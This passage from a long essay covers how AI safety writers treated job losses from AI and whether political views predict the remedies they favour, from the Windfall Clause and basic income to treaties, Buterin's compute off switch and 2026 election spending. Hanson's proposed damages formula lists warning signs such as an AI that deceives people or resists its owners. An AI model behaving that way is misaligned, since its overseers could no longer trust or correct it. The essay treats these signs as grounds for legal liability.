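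The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, tried to influence developers directly. It released an agenda for steering AI towards good jobs in May 2021, according to the Joint Center's *Partnership on AI Releases Agenda on 'Redesigning AI for Shared Prosperity'* (2021). Over the following year it studied frontline workers in the United States, India and sub-Saharan Africa whose employers had introduced AI, as its *Step 1* records. Its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) gave developers a list of signs that a system might help or harm workers. Some of the good signs come with warnings. A system that makes workers more productive can also displace them or make their jobs worse, and one that creates new paid tasks may be taking over "someone else's full-time job".

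AI safety organisations produced little research on AI's effects on workers. The Future of Life Institute's two economics grants in 2015 were small. Dafoe's agenda covered inequality and job loss, but few people were available to work on them.

### The Windfall Clause

The main exception came from Dafoe's centre in Oxford. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain them. Job loss and inequality were the first two of the four motives given for the proposal. The paper suggested that the money could pay for retraining, or serve as "unemployability insurance" for people no employer needs any more.

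The promise works like an income tax with rising rates, except that the brackets depend on a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

| Bracket, as a share of gross world product | Company's profit in the bracket | Rate | Amount owed |
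| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| **Total** | **$5,000 billion** | | **$488.12 billion** |

The company gives away just under 10% of its profit and always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, so it still has a reason to earn more.

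O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might agree because the promise costs little as long as a windfall is unlikely. They imagined a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching this profit and would then owe $488.12 billion a year forever. They estimated the present cost of signing at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They say they discounted future payments at 10% a year, but at exactly that rate the cost is about $980 million, which is more than twice the donor's gift but still affordable for a large technology company.

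In response to the objection that governments should simply tax such profits, they conceded that taxation might be better overall. They defended the clause on practical grounds, because it needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority and the money can cross borders, which tax revenue rarely does. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly presents the clause as a middle way, and reports concern that taxes alone may not be enough if a few laboratories monopolise the profits.

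The clause would do little for most workers who lose a job to AI. World output was roughly $110 trillion in 2024, so a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed about $110 billion. At $200 billion it would owe $0.9 billion. If competition among AI companies kept prices and profits low, millions of people could lose their jobs without any company owing anything. O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with who would receive the gains from very advanced AI. That concern is closer to the field's usual interest in extreme outcomes than to the Partnership on AI's interviews with workers.

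### The reasons safety writers gave

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, explained in print why it gave effects on workers lower priority. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists "technological disemployment" among the concerns the foundation had "not examined closely". In a 2016 essay with the same title, Karnofsky gave three reasons for putting this kind of harm behind accidents and misuse: he expected it to develop gradually, "with opportunities to respond as it develops"; he thought it less extreme and less likely to be a global catastrophe; and he thought it "somewhat less neglected".

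Karnofsky added that this ranking "could easily change". It seems to have changed little by the mid-2020s, when Open Philanthropy's programme page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, invited proposals on AI governance in six areas: technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis and threat modelling. Labour was not one of these areas, though a project on wages might have fitted into the last.

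The claim that effects on workers were not neglected was accurate in 2016, when economists and the White House were already working on them. It was less true of the effects of very advanced AI, because most labour economists studied the automation of particular tasks and few asked what would happen to wages if machines could do nearly everything.

The claim that society could respond as the harm developed is weaker. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, workers who lost their wages would also lose the power to demand a response, so even a slow change could be hard to reverse.

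Yudkowsky gave almost the opposite reason in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (July 2013). He guessed that AI would never cause mass unemployment, because a fast takeoff would leave companies no time to adopt earlier versions. People would then either live happily or die, "after which human unemployment would be zero". He urged young economists to study how quickly an AI could improve itself "rather than post-AI macroeconomics which may not actually exist".

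Karnofsky set job losses aside because he thought they would come slowly, and Yudkowsky because he thought AI would arrive too fast for them to occur. Neither reason applies to a ten-year transition, which is long enough for millions of people to lose their jobs but perhaps too short for legislatures to rebuild the tax system.

A third reason, that talk about jobs would distract from extinction, is harder to find in texts of the time. An undated answer on an AI safety website, *Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?*, calls job loss "a real concern" but "not the kind of life-and-death risk for humanity that we focus on". This states a priority but doesn't mention distraction. The clearest account is Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which says the community had long worried that taking up ordinary people's concerns would come at the expense of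 existential risk and might push it out of legislation. The fear may well be old, but this later recollection is weaker evidence of it than a text from the time would be.

### Did they expect the market to adjust?

People who trust markets might have ignored labour because they expected displaced workers to find new jobs. Some safety writers said this. Yudkowsky began his 2013 post with an economy that uses 30 units of labour to make 10 hot dogs, at two units each, and 10 buns, at one unit each. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the same workers can make 15 of each, and nobody needs to be idle. He thought history had worked this way, since the share of people who farm fell from 95% to 2% without leaving the rest unemployed.

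Yudkowsky looked mostly to policy to explain why jobs had not come back after the 2008 recession. He suggested that central banks had kept too little money in circulation, and that licensing rules, the risk of lawsuits and high effective tax rates on poor families discouraged hiring. One commenter called some of these "your libertarian examples" and pointed out that New York's limit on taxis dated from 1937, so it could not explain a problem that began in 2008. Yudkowsky replied that he had not seen a more impressive argument for technological unemployment.

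But the post doesn't show that he trusted markets to look after workers in general. He also called income tax on the poorest fifth of Americans immoral, and thought cutting it would probably require higher taxes on the wealthy. He deferred to a model by Robin Hanson on what would happen if AI gradually overtook people at one job after another. Hanson had great confidence in markets but still predicted that they could drive wages down to almost nothing. In his model, machines at first make workers more productive and raise their wages, but eventually replace them, and wages then fall as fast as the price of computers.

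Karnofsky said more flatly that workers would adjust. In *Technological unemployment AI vs. most important century AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he asked whether self-driving lorries would leave 3 million American drivers unemployed, and answered, "Of course not - they'd get other jobs." He mainly argued that an AI able to keep those people out of work for good would have to be far more versatile than most people imagine. Such an AI would be close to the kind he already considered the most important problem.

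This is evidence that an assumption about markets helped to keep labour off the agenda, but it is not good evidence that the assumption was libertarian. *For the last time, robots do not cause unemployment* (2013), from the mainstream Washington think tank Brookings, made the same argument. Tyler Cowen, an economist who described his own brand of libertarianism in a 2020 blog post, expected trouble for workers. He answered Yudkowsky that British workers had waited more than fifty years for big wage gains from the Industrial Revolution. Kevin Drum also expected trouble, writing in the left-leaning magazine Mother Jones. His *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution* (2013) argued that a machine that can do anything a person can do "will just create more robot employment".

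Safety writers also drew on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A commenter on the LessWrong post *In defense of technological unemployment as the main AI* used it to argue that people could still have jobs even if AI were better at every task, and that the real danger is therefore conflict with AI systems.

The principle guarantees that people can find something to trade, but not that they can earn a living from it. Suppose a machine makes 100 parts an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, a person makes 10 parts an hour, and companies can buy as many machines as they like. No employer will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. Korinek and Stiglitz discuss this case, in which the value of a person's work falls below the cost of staying alive. The dispute is therefore about how good and how cheap AI will become, and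 people who favor markets can disagree about that.

### Basic income

Several technology founders did take job loss seriously, and proposed regular payments to everyone. In January 2016, shortly after helping to found OpenAI, Sam Altman announced that Y Combinator would fund research on a basic income. The resulting study gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. In a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land, with the proceeds going to all adults. Musk said in November 2016 that automation would probably lead to a basic income "or something like that". Later, after moving to the right politically, he predicted a "universal high income".

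Basic income has supporters on the left and the right, and a person's view of markets is a poor guide to whether they support it. Martin Luther King called for a guaranteed income in 1967. In 2006 the libertarian Charles Murray proposed replacing the whole welfare state with $10,000 a year for each adult. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape, praised free markets in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" but wrote there that a basic income would turn people into zoo animals. In a 2022 LessWrong survey, respondents favoured a basic income but also wanted slightly lower taxes.

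A basic income also solves only part of the problem, because it replaces wages but gives people no say over the software that manages them, which was AI Now's main concern. Campolo and colleagues wrote that basic income needed "much more study". Because a basic income depends on the government continuing to pay, it offers little protection if the government no longer needs its citizens' work.

### The Intelligence Curse

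That last danger is the subject of a series of essays from April 2025. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, made the comparison with oil-funded rentier states, which Kulveit and colleagues had also used, the centre of their argument. The rulers of such states gain less from schools, roads and healthy workers, and Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect in stages:

1. Companies stop hiring junior staff, because AI can do their work.
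2. Layoffs spread upwards through the organisation.
3. Machines, energy and the money to buy them matter more to production than people do, and anyone without capital loses the chance to rise.
4. Governments and companies that earn their income from AI lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people.

The comparison has limits. Krugman calls the resource curse a "familiar though controversial proposition", and notes that most discussion of it has concerned small or poor countries. Norway built strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still provides generous public services. This suggests that the institutions a country has when the new income arrives make a large difference. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, unlike the economy Drago and Laine describe.

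The essays came out of the AI safety community. Drago and Laine thanked dozens of readers, including David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. When they posted *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, a commenter said that they seemed to avoid mentioning extinction. Drago and Laine replied that the audience was "primarily not LessWrong", and that they did mention catastrophic risks, which were enough to justify work on alignment.

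### Company research and the evidence on jobs

AI companies also began to study work, using data that academics could not easily get. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. Anthropic's Economic Index, launched in February 2025, matches conversations with Claude to tasks in the American government's database of occupations, which Frey and Osborne had also used. In the first edition, 57% of use helped people with a task and 43% automated it. These figures don't show whether anyone lost a job, only how people use Claude, and Anthropic decides which data to release.

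Some early researchers now give much more attention to AI's effects on workers. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which left economics to others. In May 2025, as head of Anthropic, he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

Nothing of that size had happened by late 2026. Smaller effects are hard to measure, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI. Layoff counts also leave out people who were never hired, and Drago and Laine expect the damage to begin with them. So the absence of mass unemployment is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2013 guess that AI would not become a significant cause of unemployment within 15 years, but it doesn't rule out an early effect on new graduates.

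### Jobs as a way to reach the public

In 2026 some people in AI safety argued that the field had been wrong to separate job loss from extinction. Grace (2026) called the two "basically the same issue" in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, and thought they would happen together in likely scenarios.

Others made a political argument for addressing jobs. An article in Transformer proposed starting with jobs, surveillance and children's safety, building a large coalition, and then using it to draw attention to extinction risk. The article cited a poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. It also described a protest outside Anthropic's office that March, which drew at most a couple of hundred people with signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". An AI-generated picture of the protest instead showed a dense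 crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". Soares and Yudkowsky had met Senator Bernie Sanders in February, although Yudkowsky's libertarian past might suggest different allies.

Leicht objected that a movement with so many causes would eventually drop extinction as a concern, and that popular measures, such as a ban on new data centres, often make poor policy. His objection resembles the older fear of distraction. But the people he disagrees with mostly share his priorities. John Sherman, who runs a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that extinction was his main concern and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Such a campaign could make job loss much more prominent in AI safety without funding any research on wages.

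## Do political views predict which remedies people favour?

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still favour opposite remedies, such as having governments restrict access to chips or making models available to everyone. So politics might affect which remedies the founders favour, even if it had little effect on which dangers they studied.

The most explicit theory of how political views affect which remedies people favour comes from a talk Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave in Boston in 2024. *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) starts from two trends. The first is that technology lets a talented person affect far more people than before, since one engineer's change can reach a billion users. The second is that bureaucracies keep growing, and nobody inside them has much reason to stop the growth.

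Ngo thinks people who worry about the first trend tend to see AI risk as anarchy. Making a biological weapon used to take a leading biologist, and AI might put one within reach of any terrorist. The natural response is central control over who gets powerful systems, which Ngo thinks would appeal most to Democrats and East Coast elites. People who worry about bureaucracy see AI risk as concentration of power, in which a few officials or companies decide what AI tells a whole country. Their response is openness and decentralisation, which he associates with Republicans, West Coast elites and above all Elon Musk.

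Ngo said he leaned towards the second camp and guessed that most of his listeners leaned towards the first. He thought both had a point, and worried that they would become as hostile to each other as the two parties are. He suggested reconciling them on the model of the American Constitution, whose checks and balances guard against both dangers.

### The left also fears concentrated power

One reader objected that the American left also worries about concentrated power. The left complains that a few large technology companies have enormous influence and answer to nobody, and it had recently revived antitrust law, which is meant to break up such firms. Many critics of these companies also distrust the security agencies that buy software from Palantir, the data company Thiel co-founded. If these critics came to believe that AI was extremely powerful, they would probably not want to hand it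 to a central authority.

Ngo agreed about corporate power, but answered that the 2024 election had set insiders against outsiders, and that insiders find it hard to oppose the growth of the state. The people he knew in government were the most inclined to see AI risk as a risk of anarchy. If the division is instead between insiders and outsiders, populists of the left and right should end up on the same side, and party should be a poor guide to the remedies people favour.

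Others objected to Ngo's use of Musk as an example. A reader pointed out that Musk would benefit from centralisation, and that his company's chatbot, Grok, for a time had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed a new employee. Ngo conceded that he should have separated a group's platform from his guesses about its motives. He wrote that the motive might be more accurately described as favouring decentralisation until you can centralise power yourself, though he thought Musk also had some principled belief in decentralisation.

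### Yudkowsky and Thiel change places

Yudkowsky once wanted a small private team to build safe AI first, partly because he thought no ban would hold. But in March 2023 he called for a ban in a Time magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He proposed shutting down all the large computer clusters that train AI, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wrote that if a country built one anyway, other states should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

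Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, Yudkowsky said he would call the book a success only if it contributed to an effective treaty. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which cites separate agreements that set up nuclear inspections, limited the spread of nuclear weapons and reduced arsenals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk.

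Yudkowsky did not become a social democrat along the way. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he still counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. He accepts that his treaty rests on force. But he distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid, as with a known law, from force that could come from anyone at any time. He then sorts products by whom they endanger:

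- If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, the matter is by default between them and the company.
- If it endangers people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live.
- If it kills people on the other side of the planet, countries have to negotiate.

Yudkowsky puts superintelligence in the last group. A libertarian could accept the whole scheme and still reject the treaty if they doubted that AI is so dangerous. Yudkowsky also argues that partial measures would achieve very little. Closing one coal plant slightly reduces warming, but shutting down 5% of AI research only delays the same outcome, because the remaining researchers find the missing pieces a little later.

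His opinion of governments did change. When some politicians asked him about a national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added limits on exporting chips. He wrote that politicians had sometimes proved more sensible than he had expected from reading "angry libertarian literature". In 2001 he had proposed nuclear disarmament as a test of whether the world could give up a technology. He now cites the more modest success of slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, on which Washington and Moscow cooperated even though they hated each other.

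So he abandoned two premises of his old argument, that no ban would hold and that governments would act badly, while his political label stayed roughly the same. His strict libertarianism had already weakened by 2004, almost two decades before he publicly called for a ban, so if that change made him more open to a treaty, the effect took a long time to appear.

Thiel moved in the opposite direction. He was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute and spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. As late as August 2024, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that effective altruists were "winning the arguments" about AI. The LessWrong post *Thiel on AI and Racing with China* discusses this remark.

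A year later Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes recordings in which he calls himself a "humble classical liberal" and warns of a ruler who will gain power by promising peace and safety. He calls Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg this ruler's "legionnaires" because he thinks they want a world government to stop science. Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) lists worldwide treaties and coordinated pauses in AI development among the targets of a later essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe.

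In *Part II*, a Hoover Institution interview, Thiel weighs the danger of Armageddon against that of a one-world government, rather than simply denying that technology is dangerous. According to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also considers AI the only promising way out of economic and scientific stagnation. On this view, a global halt to AI development would create a tyrannical world government and remove the way out of stagnation.

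Thiel and Yudkowsky both started with libertarian views and supported the same institute, but they now want opposite things. Ngo's model fits Thiel's position well, but not Yudkowsky's. Thiel's heavy investments in technology companies may also help explain the difference, and Lichtenberg notes how closely Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who would regulate those companies. But Thiel already had such investments when he was funding Yudkowsky's institute, so they can't fully explain it.

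### Buterin's decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and became the Future of Life Institute's main donor, has tried to avoid choosing between anarchy and control. In a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", he called his approach "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can mean defence, decentralisation or democracy. He wants people to speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others:

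- **Against disease:** better air filtration, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that researchers can develop quickly.
- **Against hacking:** secure hardware, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact without revealing the data behind it.
- **Against deception:** tools such as Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a social media post when people who usually disagree find it helpful.
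- **Against physical attack and disaster:** energy and supplies that communities can produce for themselves.

The political argument is that people who can defend themselves need a powerful protector less. Buterin's example was Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and whose cantons kept much of their independence. If defence became easy enough, a government would no longer have to watch everybody to stop a few terrorists, and Ngo's two camps would have less to disagree about.

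Buterin also ran nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let one group, such as a company, a government or an international body, monopolise it. A majority preferred the delay in every poll. His followers are not typical of the public, but the result shows that people who dislike central control may accept a slowdown.

Defence works less well against a system that outthinks the people defending against it. In January 2025 Buterin proposed stronger measures in case superintelligence arrived within a few years. He first suggested making the users, operators and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that was not enough, he suggested fitting industrial computers with a chip that needed signatures from three international bodies every week. Withholding the signatures would cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.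 The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so that the three bodies could not make exceptions.

Buterin distrusts global authorities, and the global off switch he proposes is designed to limit what they can do. It has much in common with the treaty Yudkowsky wants, but Buterin would use it only in an emergency.

### Musk, Hanson and Amodei

Musk helped found OpenAI so that no single company would control AI. In July 2017 he also told American state governors that they should regulate AI before it did serious damage. He endorsed Trump in July 2024, and about six weeks later he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophe. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. At the same time Musk was running his own AI company, whose AI he says will be safe because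 it will seek the truth. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* treats that plan as proof of how immature the field is.

Hanson's views changed least. In 2009 he hoped that shared laws and property rights would keep the peace among many AIs. In 2023 he still thought a sudden takeoff unlikely, and proposed that courts, rather than a regulator, discourage one by awarding damages of *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ. *H* is the harm to victims, *M* is a fixed positive amount, *F* is a number greater than 1, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include an AI that improves itself, deceives people or resists its owners. If *F* is 2, three signs multiply the damages by 8, and all eight by 256. A company would therefore pay heavily for a near miss, which matters because nobody could collect damages after a real catastrophe.

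Amodei's position is harder to place because he feared concentrated power but wanted to concentrate it among governments he trusted more. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he feared that autocracies would use AI to entrench themselves. He wanted a coalition of democracies to take a clear lead in AI, deny rivals the best chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined.

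In January 2026, in "The Adolescence of Technology", he also listed democracies and AI companies among those who might abuse such power. He proposed transparency laws, continued limits on chip exports, and a ban on mass domestic surveillance, even by democracies. He considered it untenable to stop the technology or slow it substantially. By September, Basu (2026) described him in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, though no change in his politics is on record for those eight months.

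The table classifies the positions of the six people, each at two dates. The danger a person fears predicts their remedy if they fear many uncontrolled actors and want central control, or if they fear concentrated power and want to spread it. Their politics predict their remedy if they are a liberal who wants central control, or a libertarian, a strong believer in markets or a supporter of Republicans who wants to avoid it. A case is unclear if the person's politics are not on record or if they favour some remedies that centralise control and others that avoid doing so.

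| Person and date | Documented politics | Danger feared | Remedy favoured | Does danger predict it? | Do politics predict it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky, 2001–04 | Former strict libertarian, "no longer sure" | Many careless projects | One safe system, built privately | Fit | Unclear |
| Yudkowsky, 2023–26 | "Liberaltarian" | Anyone, anywhere, building superintelligence | Enforced worldwide treaty | Fit | Misfit |
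| Thiel, 2006–09 | Libertarian | No clear statement about AI | Gave money to Yudkowsky's institute | Unclear | Unclear |
| Thiel, 2025–26 | "Classical liberal" | A one-world state | No treaties or global pauses | Fit | Fit |
| Musk, 2015–18 | Independent, moderate | One company's control; AI itself | An open laboratory and regulation | Unclear | Unclear |
| Musk, 2024 | Endorsed Trump | Extinction; AI trained to lie | His own "truth-seeking" AI and a state safety law | Unclear | Misfit |
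| Hanson, 2008–09 | Strong believer in markets, no party | Total war between rivals | Shared laws, property and trade | Unclear | Fit |
| Hanson, 2023 | The same | Sudden takeoff, which he thought unlikely | Liability through the courts | Unclear | Fit |
| Buterin, 2023 | No party; favours decentralisation | One group monopolising AI, among others | Widely shared defensive technology | Fit | Unclear |
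| Buterin, 2025 | The same | Superintelligence within years | Liability, then an emergency brake on computing | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amodei, 2024 | No party; favours democracies over autocracies | Autocracies with powerful AI | A coalition of democracies takes the lead | Misfit | Unclear |
| Amodei, 2026 | Gave $1 million to a network that backs both parties | Rogue AI, terrorists, rulers and AI companies | Transparency laws, chip controls, limits on states | Unclear | Unclear |

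The danger a person describes fits the remedy they favour in four cases, doesn't fit in one and is unclear in seven. Their politics fits in three cases, doesn't fit in two and is unclear in seven. Danger does slightly better, but the comparison is biased towards it because people usually describe a danger and its remedy in the same essay and make the two match. Two of the three political fits come from Hanson, who held the same view both times. The table has too few clear cases to confirm Ngo's model, but it does show that libertarian beliefs are compatible with the strictest remedy anyone has proposed.

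### What Republicans liked

AE Studio, the company that surveyed alignment researchers, also tried to interest Republicans in their work. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which it published after Trump won the 2024 election, describes the results. Its staff had spent months talking to members of the House task force on AI, senior congressional aides and researchers at think tanks. The staff explained how little anyone understands about what happens inside an AI model, and gave examples of poor security at the leading laboratories and of Chinese theft of American technology.

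The company reported that once these listeners grasped the problem, they began suggesting remedies themselves. Some wanted more money for the government's AI Safety Institute, and others wanted the Pentagon to prepare for human-level AI. The lawmakers also liked the idea of a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but were much less enthusiastic about regulation. AE Studio expected a Republican government to reject any safety measure that made AI less useful, so it looked for methods that would make systems both safer and more capable.

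A vast federal research programme is not decentralised, so Ngo's model would not have predicted that conservatives would favour it. The account needs some caution because AE Studio doesn't say how many meetings it held or name any of the lawmakers. AE Studio also does the kind of unconventional alignment research that such a programme would fund, and it admits that this made it hesitate before lobbying for one.

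Foreign policy may limit what this outreach can achieve. One commenter argued that a Republican president could make an AI deal with China if it served American interests and inspectors could verify it, since Ronald Reagan signed arms control agreements with the Soviet Union. Another replied that Republicans see China as the main threat, so they would find such a deal harder to accept than Democrats would.

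### Voters and populists

Ordinary voters differ much less by party than Ngo's model would suggest. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup found the same year that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development.

The parties disagreed more about whom to trust. According to Pew, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. The more likely reason is that a Republican was president, since a general distrust of government should have made Republicans less trusting than Democrats.

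Populists on the left and right have also begun to oppose superintelligence together, as Ngo's revised version would predict. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Rice is a political insider, so the alliance extends beyond populists. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders called that December for a national halt to new data centres.

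These allies have different reasons. At that year's National Conservatism conference, complaints about AI included lost jobs, damage to families, offence to religion, and rule by a Silicon Valley elite with no loyalty to the nation. Someone who shares those complaints might support an American ban but refuse to let an international agency inspect American chips. Some nationalists want the United States to leave the United Nations.

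Such a coalition can block a law more easily than it can write one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht describes the campaign against the moratorium as broad enough to include people who, in 2016, might have been at the Democratic convention or on the editorial board of the right-wing site Breitbart. Many of them would not accept narrow safety rules in exchange for weaker state laws, so the alliance could not easily negotiate a compromise.

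### The election money of 2026

AI companies and their investors made remedies an election issue through two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Stan (2026) explains in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that one network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

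Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so its donors evidently believe that either party could deliver the remedy they want. At least among the largest donors, a donor's company predicts which network they support better than their party does, which could reflect commercial interest as easily as sincere belief. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

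The biggest fight was within one party, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on the safety of advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether Democratic voters wanted stricter rules.

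After that both networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive races in the general election. In the largest of these, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network supported in close races also lost, so the losses may have had more to do with a bad year for Republicans than with AI. On the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

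White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. That figure combines the two industries, so we can't tell from it how much the AI money achieved. But it gives politicians in both parties a reason to doubt the value of an industry's support.

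### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the election, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the one-page accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu notes that it mentions possible future laws without specifying what they would require.

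Musk, Amodei and Brockman were among the participants in Trump's voluntary AI safety accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Musk had supported a state safety law, Amodei had funded candidates who wanted stricter rules, and Brockman had funded efforts to stop such candidates. They could all sign because the accord committed them to so little, and because refusing a president in public is risky. Afterwards they and their allies interpreted it differently. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

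One would expect a Republican administration that dislikes rules for business to favour self-regulation. Party also helps predict state policy, since Democrats governed both California and New York when those states passed the best-known safety laws. But party is a fairly weak guide. It would not have predicted Newsom's veto, Musk's support for the bill Newsom vetoed, or a Senate vote in which almost every Republican sided with the states. It predicts the positions of officials who have to support or oppose the president better than it predicts what voters or researchers want.

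The division between nationalists and internationalists may matter more for the founders' remedies than party affiliation or views on the size of government. Yudkowsky's treaty and Buterin's emergency brake both need the United States and China to cooperate. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump refused such cooperation in the week of the accord.

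## Is ideology the best explanation for the gaps?

Party politics is a poor guide to which dangers AI safety researchers studied and which remedies they favoured. But ideology can also include beliefs about technology, intelligence and the distant future, and several critics argue that a set of such beliefs led researchers to overlook the people AI already harms. If the critics are right, a libertarian and a social democrat in the field could have missed the same problems.

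### Eugenics and utopia

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the most ambitious version of this argument in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions). In a short statement also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces much of the drive to build AGI to the British and American eugenics movement.

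Gebru and Torres analysed the writings of leading figures, used investigative reporting to follow money between organisations, and drew on histories of eugenics, according to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper. They found four things that the seven ideologies share:

- **Ancestry and members.** Twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, and many people today belong to several of the seven groups.
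- **A story about the end of the world.** AGI will bring either paradise or extinction.
- **Discriminatory attitudes.** Gebru and Torres quote offensive remarks by prominent figures and point to a preoccupation with IQ that goes back to the eugenicists.
- **Rich supporters.** They name Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz, Buterin, Bankman-Fried and Andreessen.

Ideology could explain the gaps in two ways. Someone who expects AI to bring either paradise or extinction may think lost wages hardly matter. And a company that says it is protecting humanity can call itself a safety organisation while it releases harmful products and gathers power.

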